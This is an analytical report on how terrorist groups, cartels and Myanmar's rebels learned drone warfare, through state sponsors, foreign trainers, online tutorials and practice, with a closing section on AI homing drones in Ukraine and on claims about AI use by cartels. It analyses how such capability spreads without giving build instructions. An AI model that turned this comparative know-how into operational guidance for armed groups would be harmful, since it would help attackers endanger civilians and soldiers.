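Iran gave Hezbollah and the Houthis much of what IS and HTS had to build for themselves. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) judged that Hezbollah had the most advanced drone capability of any terrorist group because of Iranian help. It predicted that groups without state support would rely on commercial drones, which would limit their attacks. That prediction has held up fairly well for terrorism in Western cities but badly for civil wars such as Myanmar's.

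State-sponsored groups also buy drone equipment on the open market. Muresan writes that Hezbollah flies commercial quadcopters as well as Iranian-supplied attack drones, and that police in Spain arrested three suspects linked to the group for buying drone components. State support matters most at long range. On 19 July 2024, the Houthis hit Tel Aviv with a drone launched from Yemen, killing one person and injuring four. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes the drone as Iranian-made, and no shop-bought quadcopter could fly nearly that far.

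Some of this capability has reached groups that Iran would probably not have chosen to help. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), a Sunni jihadist group, adopted drones in mid-2023. Dass says its leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi, wanted to improve the image of a group in decline, and that the Houthis helped it obtain the drones. AQAP used them against southern Yemeni separatists, whom the Houthis were also fighting despite their religious differences with AQAP. Dass adds that Houthi weapons and expertise have reached al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, and even the IS branch there.

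UN monitors describe these dealings more cautiously. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) describes al-Shabaab's collaboration with the Houthis as "limited" and reportedly transactional, focused on training and weapons. It calls AQAP's collaboration with them opportunistic. Neither passage mentions drones. The monitoring team relies on information from UN member states, which don't publish their evidence, so its findings are official allegations. Al-Shabaab may also be trying to reduce its dependence on others. Dass cites a July 2024 UN report suggesting that the group was recruiting engineers to work on drones and 3D printing.

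### Trainers in the Lake Chad basin and the Sahel

The clearest account of an armed group sending drone instructors abroad is in the UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025). Member states told the monitors that 13 Islamic State (IS) trainers had arrived from the Middle East by late 2024 and helped Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) to acquire, assemble and use drones. ISWAP operates around Lake Chad, mainly in north-eastern Nigeria. In late December 2024 it carried out its first armed drone attack, a rudimentary one, on military sites in the Nigerian states of Borno and Yobe.

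Muresan writes that ISWAP had used drones for surveillance since at least 2020. It therefore had drone pilots for about four years before its first drone attack, which came soon after the trainers are said to have arrived. The timing fits the claim that the trainers supplied the missing skill. They may also have flown the first missions themselves, in which case those missions would be weaker evidence of what their pupils had learned. In their next report, the monitors counted seven ISWAP drone attacks from January to October 2025, compared with one in 2024.

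The claim that ISWAP then passed the skill on has less support. Dass says drone specialists from the Lake Chad basin went to the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, to help the IS branch there. In January 2026 that branch claimed an attack on the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Muresan reports that the attackers spoke a language common around Lake Chad, and that analysts inferred from this and from the skill of the attack that ISWAP's drone operators had taken part. The language is reasonable evidence of where the attackers came from, but not of who flew the drones. Muresan calls it a drone attack, while Dass says the drones were reportedly there for surveillance.

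UN reports support only part of this. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-fifth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) says that the two branches occasionally exchanged personnel, but not that any of them were drone specialists. The February 2026 report could not cover the attack in Niamey because it used information received up to 15 December 2025.

Dass also writes that several terrorist groups in the Sahel now use fibre-optic drones. None of these three UN reports mentions them in its West Africa section. If Dass is right, the groups could have bought the drones, received them from someone else or copied the idea from Ukraine, and each route would require a different amount of skill. Without a recovered drone or verified footage, the claim is best treated as an analyst's report.

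Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's coalition in the Sahel, uses armed drones more than any other group in the region but has no publicly reported foreign trainers. It first used drones in 2023. Muresan cites ACLED's count of more than 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM since then, compared with 16 ISWAP drone incidents since 2024, ten of them strikes. Muresan attributes JNIM's progress to commercial drones and experiments in the field. JNIM also fights over a much larger area than ISWAP. The monitors describe its growing links with AQAP and al-Shabaab, so those groups may have taught it privately. Still, ISWAP's 13 trainers evidently did not bring its drone activity close to JNIM's level.

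### Myanmar's self-taught builders

The best evidence that an armed movement learned from hobbyists and the internet comes from Myanmar. The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and killed more than 500 people in the following months as it crushed protests. Many young people left the cities to form new armed groups or to join ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, explains that the new groups had very few guns and little ammunition, but they had access to Chinese farm drones, which people in Myanmar already knew how to use.

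The rebel commander known as 3D, who leads the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force's drone unit, is typical of these builders. A computer technology graduate, he first tried to 3D-print rifles. When they did not work well, he turned to drones, having read that they were changing wars elsewhere. According to the New York Times report reposted by Talk With Rattan, he had no training manual and consulted other young civilians who were setting up similar units. None of his ten pilots had flown a drone before the coup, and they learned in online chat rooms how to convert farm drones into weapons.

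Geopolitical Monitor's *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar* describes how 3D's team downloaded plans, watched video tutorials and copied some ready-made designs. "We're all gamers," 3D said. The government had cut off electricity and the internet in the state, so the team relied on Starlink satellite internet and did most of its research on mobile phones. An engineer quoted in Nikkei's *How Myanmar's resistance fights with drones* said their team asks on online forums whenever it has a technical problem. That team also rewrote its drones' control program to make them fly further.

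In Myanmar, members of a Karenni force have told reporters that they asked strangers online for help and used what they learned. No comparable evidence exists for the cartels. But the New York Times, Nikkei, Geopolitical Monitor and DW all relied largely on this same force, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. The builders may also stress their ingenuity because it helps them attract donations. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) provides wider support, drawing on 17 interviews with rebels, former soldiers, journalists and analysts. Su Mon Thant, who wrote it, told DW that young people from the cities had shared their know-how with the ethnic armies, and that this helped them win the respect of larger forces that had doubted their usefulness.

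Fighters learned from training and practice as well as from the internet. ACLED describes a group, Shar Htoo Waw, that trains and supplies other drone units. *Rebel army fighters use drones to take on ruling junta* (Hassan and Ellis-Petersen) reports that fighters in the Chin National Army, most of them former civilians, spent more than a year learning to operate their drones. This kind of skill is easy to lose. The Karenni unit's best pilot, Ko Shan Gyi, had carried out dozens of successful strikes before an air force jet killed him in March 2024, at the age of 22. His comrades still had the designs for his drones, but another pilot had to develop the skill to fly them.

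### What the rebels achieved

ACLED dates the resistance's first drone attack to December 2021, ten months after the coup. Bellingcat's *Myanmar's Rebels Get Resourceful With Improvised Drones* (2022) describes tactics in the early videos as similar to those of IS but reports no connection between the groups. The videos went viral on Facebook, where they raised morale and encouraged supporters to pay for more drones.

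By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups, in over 600 places. The true number of strikes must be much higher, because ACLED counts several strikes on the same place on the same day as one event and records strikes during a battle as part of the battle. The groups' own claims are higher still, but harder to trust. One unit in Kayin State said it carried out 437 attacks in 2022 alone and killed about 200 soldiers, but Radio Free Asia could not verify this (*2 years after coup, drones turning the tide for Myanmar's armed resistance*).

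An attack on the capital shows why such claims need checking. On 4 April 2024, resistance groups sent drones against the military headquarters and an air base in Nay Pyi Taw. They said they had started a fire at the base and killed two soldiers, while the army said it had shot down seven drones. The New York Times examined satellite images and found no apparent sign of a successful strike. A later raid on an air base in Meiktila reportedly damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories, but it took nearly a year to plan.

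Drones were most effective in Operation 1027, an offensive that three established ethnic armies began in northern Shan State in October 2023. The armies had spent months buying drones in bulk from Chinese shops, and newer resistance groups that joined them contributed tactical experience. Arnold estimates that they dropped more than 20,000 bombs. A soldier who retreated from one battle said the bombs fell "like rain". By the end of 2024 the resistance as a whole had taken over 40 per cent of the country.

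Arnold gives drones much of the credit, but also stresses that the army was exhausted, and that the three groups planned well and used captured artillery against it. The self-taught builders had worked out how to use the drones, but it took older organisations with money and experienced infantry to use them on a scale that changed the war.

### How the army caught up

The army's leaders had been slow to see the value of cheap drones, partly because they already had jets. Operation 1027 changed their minds. In mid-2024 the army bought between 2,000 and 3,000 farm drones from China, and in July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare. Arnold says China helps mainly with equipment, training and production, while Russia contributes its own drones and battlefield experience.

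The army also learned from its enemies. Rebels told Reuters that they were increasingly facing the same modified Chinese drones they had used themselves. ACLED describes an October 2024 attack in which the army used drones of a design that resistance groups had long been making, though it adds that both sides may have taken their plans from the same outside source. The army also had far more money to spend on drones. Su Mon Thant told DW that while a resistance group is trying to get two drones in three months, the army can order a thousand at once.

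In January 2024 ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance and five or six by the army. By February 2025 the resistance's count had fallen below 40 and the army's had risen to nearly 50. By about May 2025 the army's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians.

Analysts blame jamming and Chinese export restrictions for the decline in the resistance's drone strikes. China began blocking drones and parts at its border in November 2024, after a request from Myanmar's government. An expert told ACLED that the price of a farm drone had risen from the equivalent of $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. But strikes had been falling since early 2024, so the restrictions can't have started the decline. Jamming is a more likely cause. One small group in Sagaing Region lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground. Part of the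 decline may also come from ACLED's method, because strikes made during the big battles of 2024 would not appear in these figures.

Arnold adds that the rebels had become complacent and kept using the same tactics. They had not switched to fibre-optic drones even in 2025, although these had been in use in Ukraine since 2024. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) mentions fibre-optic drones in Myanmar but does not say which side has them. Complacency seems an unfair explanation, because the rebels could see on their phones what worked in Ukraine but were short of the money and parts needed to copy it.

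The same article concludes that the army has reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it. Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* suggests that the resistance's loose structure helped at first, because independent units could try out many ideas, but later held it back, because fragmented command made it harder for them to work together. More recently, NDTV's *In Myanmar's Civil Strife, The Drone War Has Started Fighting Itself* described resistance groups starting to use jammers and interceptor drones of their own.

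### How many attacks armed groups have made

Counts of drone attacks by armed groups differ in what they include, so the figures below show scale rather than an exact ranking.

| Who attacked | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups worldwide | 1,122 attacks | 2006–2023 | Haugstvedt, in Combating Terrorism Center |
| Myanmar's resistance | Over 2,100 strike events | December 2021 to mid-2025 | ACLED |
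| Myanmar's army | Over 570 strikes | To about May 2025 | ACLED |
| JNIM | Over 100 cases | 2023 to early 2026 | ACLED, in Muresan |
| ISWAP | 10 strikes | 2024 to early 2026 | ACLED, in Muresan |
| ISWAP | 7 attacks | January to October 2025 | UN Security Council |

Haugstvedt's annual count of drone attacks worldwide peaks at 265 in 2023, and 91.3 per cent of all the attacks in the dataset took place in the Middle East and North Africa. That leaves fewer than 100 for the rest of the world over 18 years, which is too low if Myanmar is included. By June 2023, the Centre for Information Resilience had verified 1,400 videos of drone flights in Myanmar. Most showed attacks, and Haugstvedt's dataset must have missed or excluded nearly all of these.

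Other publications repeat the error. The introduction to the article by Horsey and colleagues says that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups happen in the Middle East and North Africa, but Horsey's own contribution calls Myanmar the most active drone theatre after Ukraine. Muresan repeats a finding that Iran-aligned groups account for the large majority of drone incidents worldwide since 2018. Such figures overstate the dominance of state sponsorship because they omit most of the attacks by the movement that relied most openly on the internet.

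## Which routes of learning mattered most?

Online networks might be able to turn motivated people with phones into a drone force by themselves. A more modest explanation of how these groups learned is that the networks mainly help groups that already have money, territory and skilled members progress faster.

The table compares the main cases and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali. Goxho (2026), in a brief for the Egmont Institute, writes that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters to use fibre-optic drones against Russian forces there. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost triple the year before, and attributes more than half of them to the FLA and JNIM. The grades apply to the route of learning, because the attacks are mostly well established.

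| Group | What it learned | Likely route | Evidence for the route | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State (IS) | Arming shop-bought drones | Its own engineers, with territory to practise in | Documented | Fly 70 drones in one day near Mosul |
| HTS | Running a large drone force | Years of its own training, perhaps some Ukrainian help | Inferred; Ukrainian help officially alleged | Use drones in the offensive that toppled Assad |
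| Houthis | Long-range one-way attacks | Iranian drones and training | Documented for the drones; officially alleged for the training | Hit Tel Aviv from Yemen |
| ISWAP | Assembling and arming drones | 13 IS trainers from the Middle East | Officially alleged | Make about ten strikes by early 2026 |
| JNIM | Arming commercial drones | Experiments in the field | Inferred | Use drones in over 100 recorded cases |
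| FLA | Flying fibre-optic drones | Ukrainian specialists | Inferred | Make a large share of Africa's insurgent drone attacks |
| Myanmar's new resistance groups | Converting, building and flying drones | Online videos, forums and chat groups, then practice | Documented, mainly by fighters' testimony | Attack army posts within a year of the coup |
| Myanmar's ethnic armies | Using drones in bulk | The new groups' experience | Inferred from interviews | Drop over 20,000 bombs in Operation 1027 |
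| Jalisco cartel | Dropping explosives | Its own workshops and drone unit | Documented | Make at least 42 attacks in five years |
| Mexican cartels | Flying FPV drones into targets | Training in Ukraine, or hired veterans | Officially alleged | Make a few FPV attacks from 2025 |
| Colombian guerrillas and FARC dissidents | Dropping explosives | Former FARC explosives experts and hired technicians | Inferred from interviews | Make 333 attacks on the security forces in 2025 |
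| IS supporters abroad | Building and arming drones | Online lessons | Inferred | Very little; police stopped most known plots |

Only Myanmar's new groups combine good evidence of online learning with a large result, so the bolder claim depends heavily on them.

### Can online networks do it alone?

Ta Yoke Gyi drove long-distance buses before Myanmar's coup. By 2024 he led a rebel drone unit in the south-east of the country. The unit started with small DJI drones for reconnaissance. Reuters' *Learning from Myanmar’s rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024) reports that the unit then built larger, armed drones from instructions that experts had posted on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Three other resistance members described similar methods. His case is useful evidence because much of the other testimony comes from a single Karenni force led by a computer graduate. It suggests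 that the leader of such a unit doesn't need a technical background, although Reuters does not say who else was in his unit.

The unit also tested its drones for four to five months, which it could not have done online. Ta Yoke Gyi's fighters belonged to a larger rebel force, could order components from online shops, and had somewhere to crash drones without being reported to the police. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), a United Nations study of Myanmar, likewise lists commercial components and improvised production as causes of the rapid spread, alongside open-source knowledge and decentralised sharing networks.

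IS supporters in Europe and North America have had similar instructions and achieved far less. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, says that most lone-actor drone plots have failed, even though online material makes weaponisation easier. Investigators in Türkiye found a 14-year-old boy with manuals on drones and bomb-making. This is better evidence that someone read such material than most plots provide, but Dass does not mention the boy having a drone. The comparison with Myanmar is imperfect because police arrested many of these people early, and nobody knows what they would have achieved if they had worked undisturbed for five months with a few friends.

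Comparing groups within Myanmar is fairer, because they could all watch the same videos. *Adaptation and Innovation*, a 2024 master's thesis, used interviews and open sources to study the resistance's drone units and found regional differences in how they used drones. It also examined whether groups needed a network of technical experts, financial backers and logistical support to move from buying drones to making them. ACLED found that groups' resources affected their ability to get and use drones. The Kachin Independence Army, one of the larger ethnic armies, could overcome the Myanmar military's jamming, while smaller groups had to change tactics.

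Online networks can therefore replace an instructor for people who want to build and fly fairly simple armed drones, if they have somewhere to practise. This may also be true of basic FPV attacks, since some of Myanmar's self-taught pilots flew drones into targets. There is no good example of a group that used online learning alone to keep up with an army that was jamming its drones.

### Do they mainly help groups that are already strong?

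The modest claim fits most of the table, from IS, with its engineers and territory, to the ethnic armies behind Operation 1027.

Two related groups in Nigeria offer a rough comparison. *Miniature Menace*, an older U.S. Air Force article, argued that Boko Haram could have benefited greatly from drones but had never built the international network it needed to import them. ISWAP grew out of Boko Haram and fights in much the same region, but it belongs to IS, which reportedly sent it trainers. Drones also became cheaper and better in the meantime, so the tie to IS explains only part of the difference between them.

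Myanmar's new groups are a problem for the modest claim, because they began with hardly any guns, money or territory. They acquired these later, partly through donations from people who had seen videos of their attacks, so social media helped them fund their drones as well as learn about them. Zachary Abuza, of the National War College in Washington, told DW that the ethnic armies may have been experimenting with drones before the students arrived.

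The later decline in drone strikes is even better evidence that knowledge was not the main limit. The tutorials remained available in 2024 and 2025, but the resistance's strikes fell as jamming spread and components became scarce. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reports that a drone that once cost $500 to build now costs $6,000, and that resistance groups can't even buy batteries. It says they also stopped using drones because jammed ones were crashing in residential areas and killing civilians.

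A state sponsor still makes the largest difference to what a group can do. Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* summarises a comparison based on case studies, ACLED data and an American database of terrorist incidents. State-sponsored groups, especially those backed by Iran, had progressed furthest and used military-grade drones in precision strikes. Terrorist groups without a sponsor looked more like Mexican cartels, relying on commercial drones, improvised modifications and scattered suppliers.

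The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis* describes how Iran and Hezbollah build up an ally by courting a group, training and arming it, and eventually teaching it to make its own weapons from commercially available components. The last step matters most for the spread of capability, because a group that can build its own drones depends less on shipments.

The modest claim is closer to the truth, though new movements can find money and allies faster than it implies. Nobody can say how much time online learning saves, since that would require comparing two similar groups, one with the internet and one without. Myanmar's new groups needed less time than IS to make their first drone attack, but IS had older drones and fewer examples to copy.

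### What predicts adoption?

Case studies mostly cover groups that acquired drones. To find out what sets those groups apart, researchers also need to study groups that never adopted them. Chávez and Swed (2024) did this in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, using data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. They took the groups from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks, and tested which characteristics predicted that a group would adopt a drone programme.

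Chávez and Swed found that the strongest predictor of whether a group pursued drones was its ties to other armed groups. The small literature at the time had given the impression that the typical user was a jihadist group in the Middle East with territory and Iranian sponsorship, and they confirmed that Iranian sponsorship was a significant factor. Groups that attacked more intensively and groups involved in the drug trade were also more likely to pursue drones.

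The result about affiliations is consistent with the view that groups learn from people they know, but other explanations are possible. An ally might send an instructor, or it might send money, drones or only an encouraging example. A large and successful group may also attract both allies and engineers, in which case the alliance did not cause the drone programme. These explanations are hard to separate in the case of the Pakistani Taliban. Dass thinks that closer collaboration with al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban probably helped the group adopt drones, but does not establish what the groups shared.

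None of these predictors measures what a group's members watched or downloaded, so the study can't show that alliances matter more than online networks. Allied groups may also do much of their teaching online.

At a 2022 conference, Chávez and Swed presented "Drone Webs", a study aimed more directly at this question, on how drone innovation spreads through social networks. The project's page, *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Swed, 2019), lists the presentation but no published paper with that title. It also lists a 2026 dataset on innovation and adoption by armed groups, which other researchers could use to test whether innovation spreads this way.

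The period the data cover is another limitation. Chávez and Swed say in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that only groups with higher capacity adopted drones at first, until better commercial models opened the technology to many others around 2013. The first 18 years of the 25-year sample therefore come from a time when most groups had little chance of adopting drones. The sample also ends before the coup in Myanmar and the full-scale war in Ukraine. Affiliations may matter less now that drones are better and examples are all over social media, or they may matter more if FPV drones have made experienced instructors more valuable.

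A more recent review, *The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems* by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, points in a similar direction. It surveyed academic and other published work and listed network ties, easy access, training and low cost among the factors that help terrorists use drones. It listed as barriers the skill needed to modify a drone, the difficulty of getting munitions, the risk of exposing the operator and the limited lethality of attacks so far. It concluded that the enabling factors were outpacing the barriers. Because the review draws on earlier studies, it is not an independent test of the result about networks.

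### Money, organisation and industry

Well before FPV drones became common, political scientists had theories about why military innovations spread unevenly. The best known is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, the spread of an innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity covers the cost of each unit and whether civilian demand helps to pay for the technology. Organisational capital is an organisation's capacity to change how it works, which Horowitz expects to be lower in organisations that are older, define their task narrowly, or spend little on experiments.

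Horowitz applied the theory to aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, which costs little but requires an organisation to change a great deal. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing. Ties between groups helped it spread to others, and Chávez and Swed later found something similar for drones.

The theory fits cheap drones fairly well. Each costs little, and hobbyists, farmers and photographers have paid for most of the development. Myanmar's army, which had jets and an established way of fighting, was slow to see their value, while groups only a few months old adopted them quickly. But the ethnic armies, which were decades old, got the most out of drones, so age was not much of an obstacle once others had shown what drones could do.

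FPV warfare is also more expensive than the price of a single drone suggests. A group can afford one attack at $700, but flying a thousand drones a month, as an army might, costs $700,000 a month, and most of the drones won't come back. Adoption-capacity theory would predict that many groups try FPV drones but only the richer ones use them in large numbers. That is roughly what happened with other cheap drones in Myanmar.

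Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, were more sceptical about the spread of drones. They argued that an advanced weapon requires laboratories, testing and production facilities, and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and that its users need organisational and infrastructural support. They studied surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such systems. They concluded that fears about the diffusion of drone warfare "appear significantly exaggerated".

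This conclusion was reasonable for the drones studied, but the argument about industry doesn't fit cheap FPV drones well. An FPV drone can do part of a loitering munition's job, and the group flying it doesn't need a laboratory because electronics companies and open-source developers have already done the development work. An armed group can also accept a higher failure rate than a defence ministry would. The argument does apply when a group needs something the consumer market doesn't sell, such as reliable resistance to military jamming or software trained to recognise its enemy's vehicles.

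Later events fit the argument about support better. IS's drone attacks fell sharply after it lost its cities, and Myanmar's rebels suffered when their supply routes closed. FPV drones need less support than a Predator, but they still need people to charge batteries, make repairs and train pilots. Overall, Horowitz better explains why so many groups have adopted cheap drones, while Gilli and Gilli help explain why few of them can keep up with a well-equipped army.

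### Why the evidence can mislead

Researchers can read public channels, but they may hear of a lesson in a camp in the Sahel only if someone defects or an intelligence service tells the UN. Online teaching may therefore look more important than it is. But people who watch without posting leave hardly any trace, so online learning could also be more common than it appears.

Some groups also say more about their methods than others. Myanmar's resistance wants sympathy and donations, so its builders give interviews and describe how they taught themselves. JNIM has no such reason to talk to foreign reporters. The best evidence for online learning may therefore come from Myanmar partly because the rebels there were willing to discuss it. JNIM's fighters could have watched the same tutorials, or learned from an excellent teacher unknown to outsiders.

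Failures leave even less evidence. The Meiktila air base raid in Myanmar is unusual because the groups behind it admitted to ACLED that they had lost a dozen drones in trials and in the operation. A group that loses its only two drones in trials and goes back to rifles will probably not appear in any count of drone attacks. Chávez and Swed's sample includes groups without drones, which is an advantage over case studies, but a group that tried and failed in private looks the same in such data as one that never tried. That difference matters a great deal for judging how hard it is to learn to use drones.

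Groups can also develop similar methods without any contact. Two groups that buy the same camera drone to attack the same kind of army post will probably find similar solutions. This could explain the resemblance Seldon reports between cartels and unsponsored terrorist groups, since both buy from the same market. Criminals can also innovate on their own. In July 2025, Colombia's navy intercepted an uncrewed smuggling vessel built for remote control over a satellite link. War on the Rocks traces the vessel to Latin America's own criminal history rather than to a foreign war.

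Outside training can also be hard to detect, because a group that Iran has trained to build drones from commercial components may produce something that looks home-made. Scholars who compare old manuscripts trace copying through shared mistakes, since two scribes rarely make the same mistake independently. Similarly, if two groups' drones shared an odd and unnecessary feature, or an error from a particular manual, that would be much stronger evidence of copying than the fact that both groups dropped a grenade from a quadcopter.

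## Have armed groups begun to use AI?

Terrorist groups already use chatbots to write and translate propaganda, and the Jalisco cartel reportedly uses AI for fraud. But no public evidence from a seized drone, court file or verified video shows a non-state armed group attacking with a drone that uses software to recognise a target or home in on one. The armies in Ukraine have gone from testing such software to using it on a large scale in little more than a year, so armed groups now have far more to copy, buy or capture.

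### How far Russia and Ukraine have got

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale. Both had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023, with poor results. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested similar drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. Both armies had instead turned to fibre-optic drones, which were simple enough to make in large numbers.

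That assessment is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI homing on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed, and from spring 2026 they were hitting Russian supply convoys well behind the front. *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry has an obvious interest in advertising Ukraine's industry, and the 70 systems do very different jobs. The ministry also wants every front-line drone to have such software, which means that many still don't.

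The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack. Russia seems to have dropped this step in at least some of its drones. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, an operator had sent the drone towards the station, where it was meant to choose its exact target by itself. It had a camera but no antenna, so nobody could have steered it. Ukrainian experts said its code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. The code is better evidence that the drone could recognise targets than the missing antenna is, since a drone on a preset course doesn't need an antenna either.

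Reporters photographed the small computers inside two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The drones' existence is therefore well documented, but the account of what this one did comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and investigators. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have done the same earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a one-off test near Bakhmut two years before. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

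By December 2026 Russia was attacking Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones that had autonomous guidance. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted roughly 60 to 65 over 48 hours. He thinks Russia is using the city as a test range and that residents' videos show its engineers what the drones hit. He is inferring Russia's motives, but his theory would explain why Russia flies the drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down.

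### Why homing helps, and where it fails

A pilot flying by radio often loses the picture just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to a jammer. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official's 2024 estimate that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent. Terminal homing guides the drone through those last seconds by finding the marked target in each new camera image, so it needs no signal that a jammer could interrupt.

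Homing doesn't help if the pilot loses contact with the drone before finding a target to mark. One Ukrainian manufacturer told interviewers in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. The Institute for the Study of War also cites a developer who found that homing normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target, had trouble with moving targets and could not recognise anything from 500 metres.

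Target-recognition software has little information to use when a vehicle covers only a few pixels, and good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive. Snow can cause errors if the software was trained mostly on summer images of the same fields. People can also disguise the target. After Operation Spider's Web, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that they would look less like a drone's stored images.

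Recognising a target is harder for software than homing in on one that a person has already picked out. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see, although the developers had trained the software on footage of such tanks. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems claimed over 80 per cent certainty for its model and expected the next version to match the best pilots. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that software trained on its 5 million labelled battlefield images detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in its video streams. That software analyses video for commanders, and software running on a cheap drone's small computer would probably do worse.

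Drone software can also fail. The Zaporizhzhia drone had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks, but The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building and exploded short of them. In Kyiv, jamming can still push a drone off course without stopping it. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, told the Financial Times that such a drone normally keeps searching until it runs out of fuel. Under a different setting, it strikes wherever it is. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, also reports Beskrestnov's view that jammers can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them, and that the missiles that do work are all imported.

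### Is there AI on the cartels' drones?

Nearly every drone has software that helps it fly, so writers who count that software as AI can describe almost any drone attack as an AI attack, and some have. OECD's *Mexican Drug Cartels Use AI-Enabled Drones to Escalate Violence* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the cartels' bomb-dropping drones as AI-enabled on the grounds that drones with "autonomous or semi-autonomous navigation and targeting" count as AI systems. Most of the attacks it refers to needed only a pilot, a camera drone and a bomb. An AI system wrote the entry, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

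For about a decade, many ordinary camera drones have been able to follow a cyclist or a skier and keep them in the picture. This counts as target-following software under the definition used here, so some armed groups almost certainly own it. But its makers designed it to film from a distance, and nobody has publicly shown that a group used it to hit someone. It could help with surveillance by keeping a car in view without the pilot having to steer all the time.

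*Importing Warfare*, the August 2026 opinion article in Small Wars Journal, makes the boldest recent claims. It says AI gives the cartels better flight control, "quickly flattens the learning curve for new drone pilots" and makes missions more likely to succeed. It cites no source, describes no incident and names no cartel that has used AI this way. Better flight control may mean only that newer drones are steadier, which is true but has little to do with AI. The claim about pilots could refer to a chatbot, a simulator or a drone that is easier to fly.

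Examining seized drones would be a good way to check, because homing software needs an onboard computer, and investigators can sometimes read what is on it, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Mexican forces have captured many drones. Bunker (2026), in *Los Metros Faction of the Cártel del Golfo (CDG) Arsenal of Explosives*, describes an October 2025 raid on a safe house in Reynosa, near the Texas border, where police and soldiers found 18 drones. They included racing-type drones for one-way attacks and a model for heavy loads. The cartel also had several kinds of counter-drone equipment. Bunker's summary does not mention AI, but this is only mild evidence against the claim, since officers who seize drones may never examine the software.

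When reports on cartels give details about AI, they mostly describe extortion and fraud. Small Wars Journal's *AI and the Rewiring of Organized Crime* (2026) says that the Jalisco cartel's innovation is automated extortion. DroneXL (2026), which summarises a report in Wired en Español, lists the cartel's AI-assisted fraud separately from its drone units, but a reader could easily combine the two and mistakenly infer that the drones use AI. Brookings mentions AI navigation only in a forecast about smuggling by sea.

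C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026) describes Hezbollah beating Israeli jamming with fibre-optic drones. Their pilots can see the target until the final seconds before impact, so they have much less need for homing software. Hezbollah's experience and Iranian sponsor might make it a more likely user of AI, but there is still no example that anyone could examine to support Gamba's claim that it and three other groups deploy AI-assisted drones. The claim may be right if Iran has supplied weapons with such software.

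### Is crude software good enough for a terrorist?

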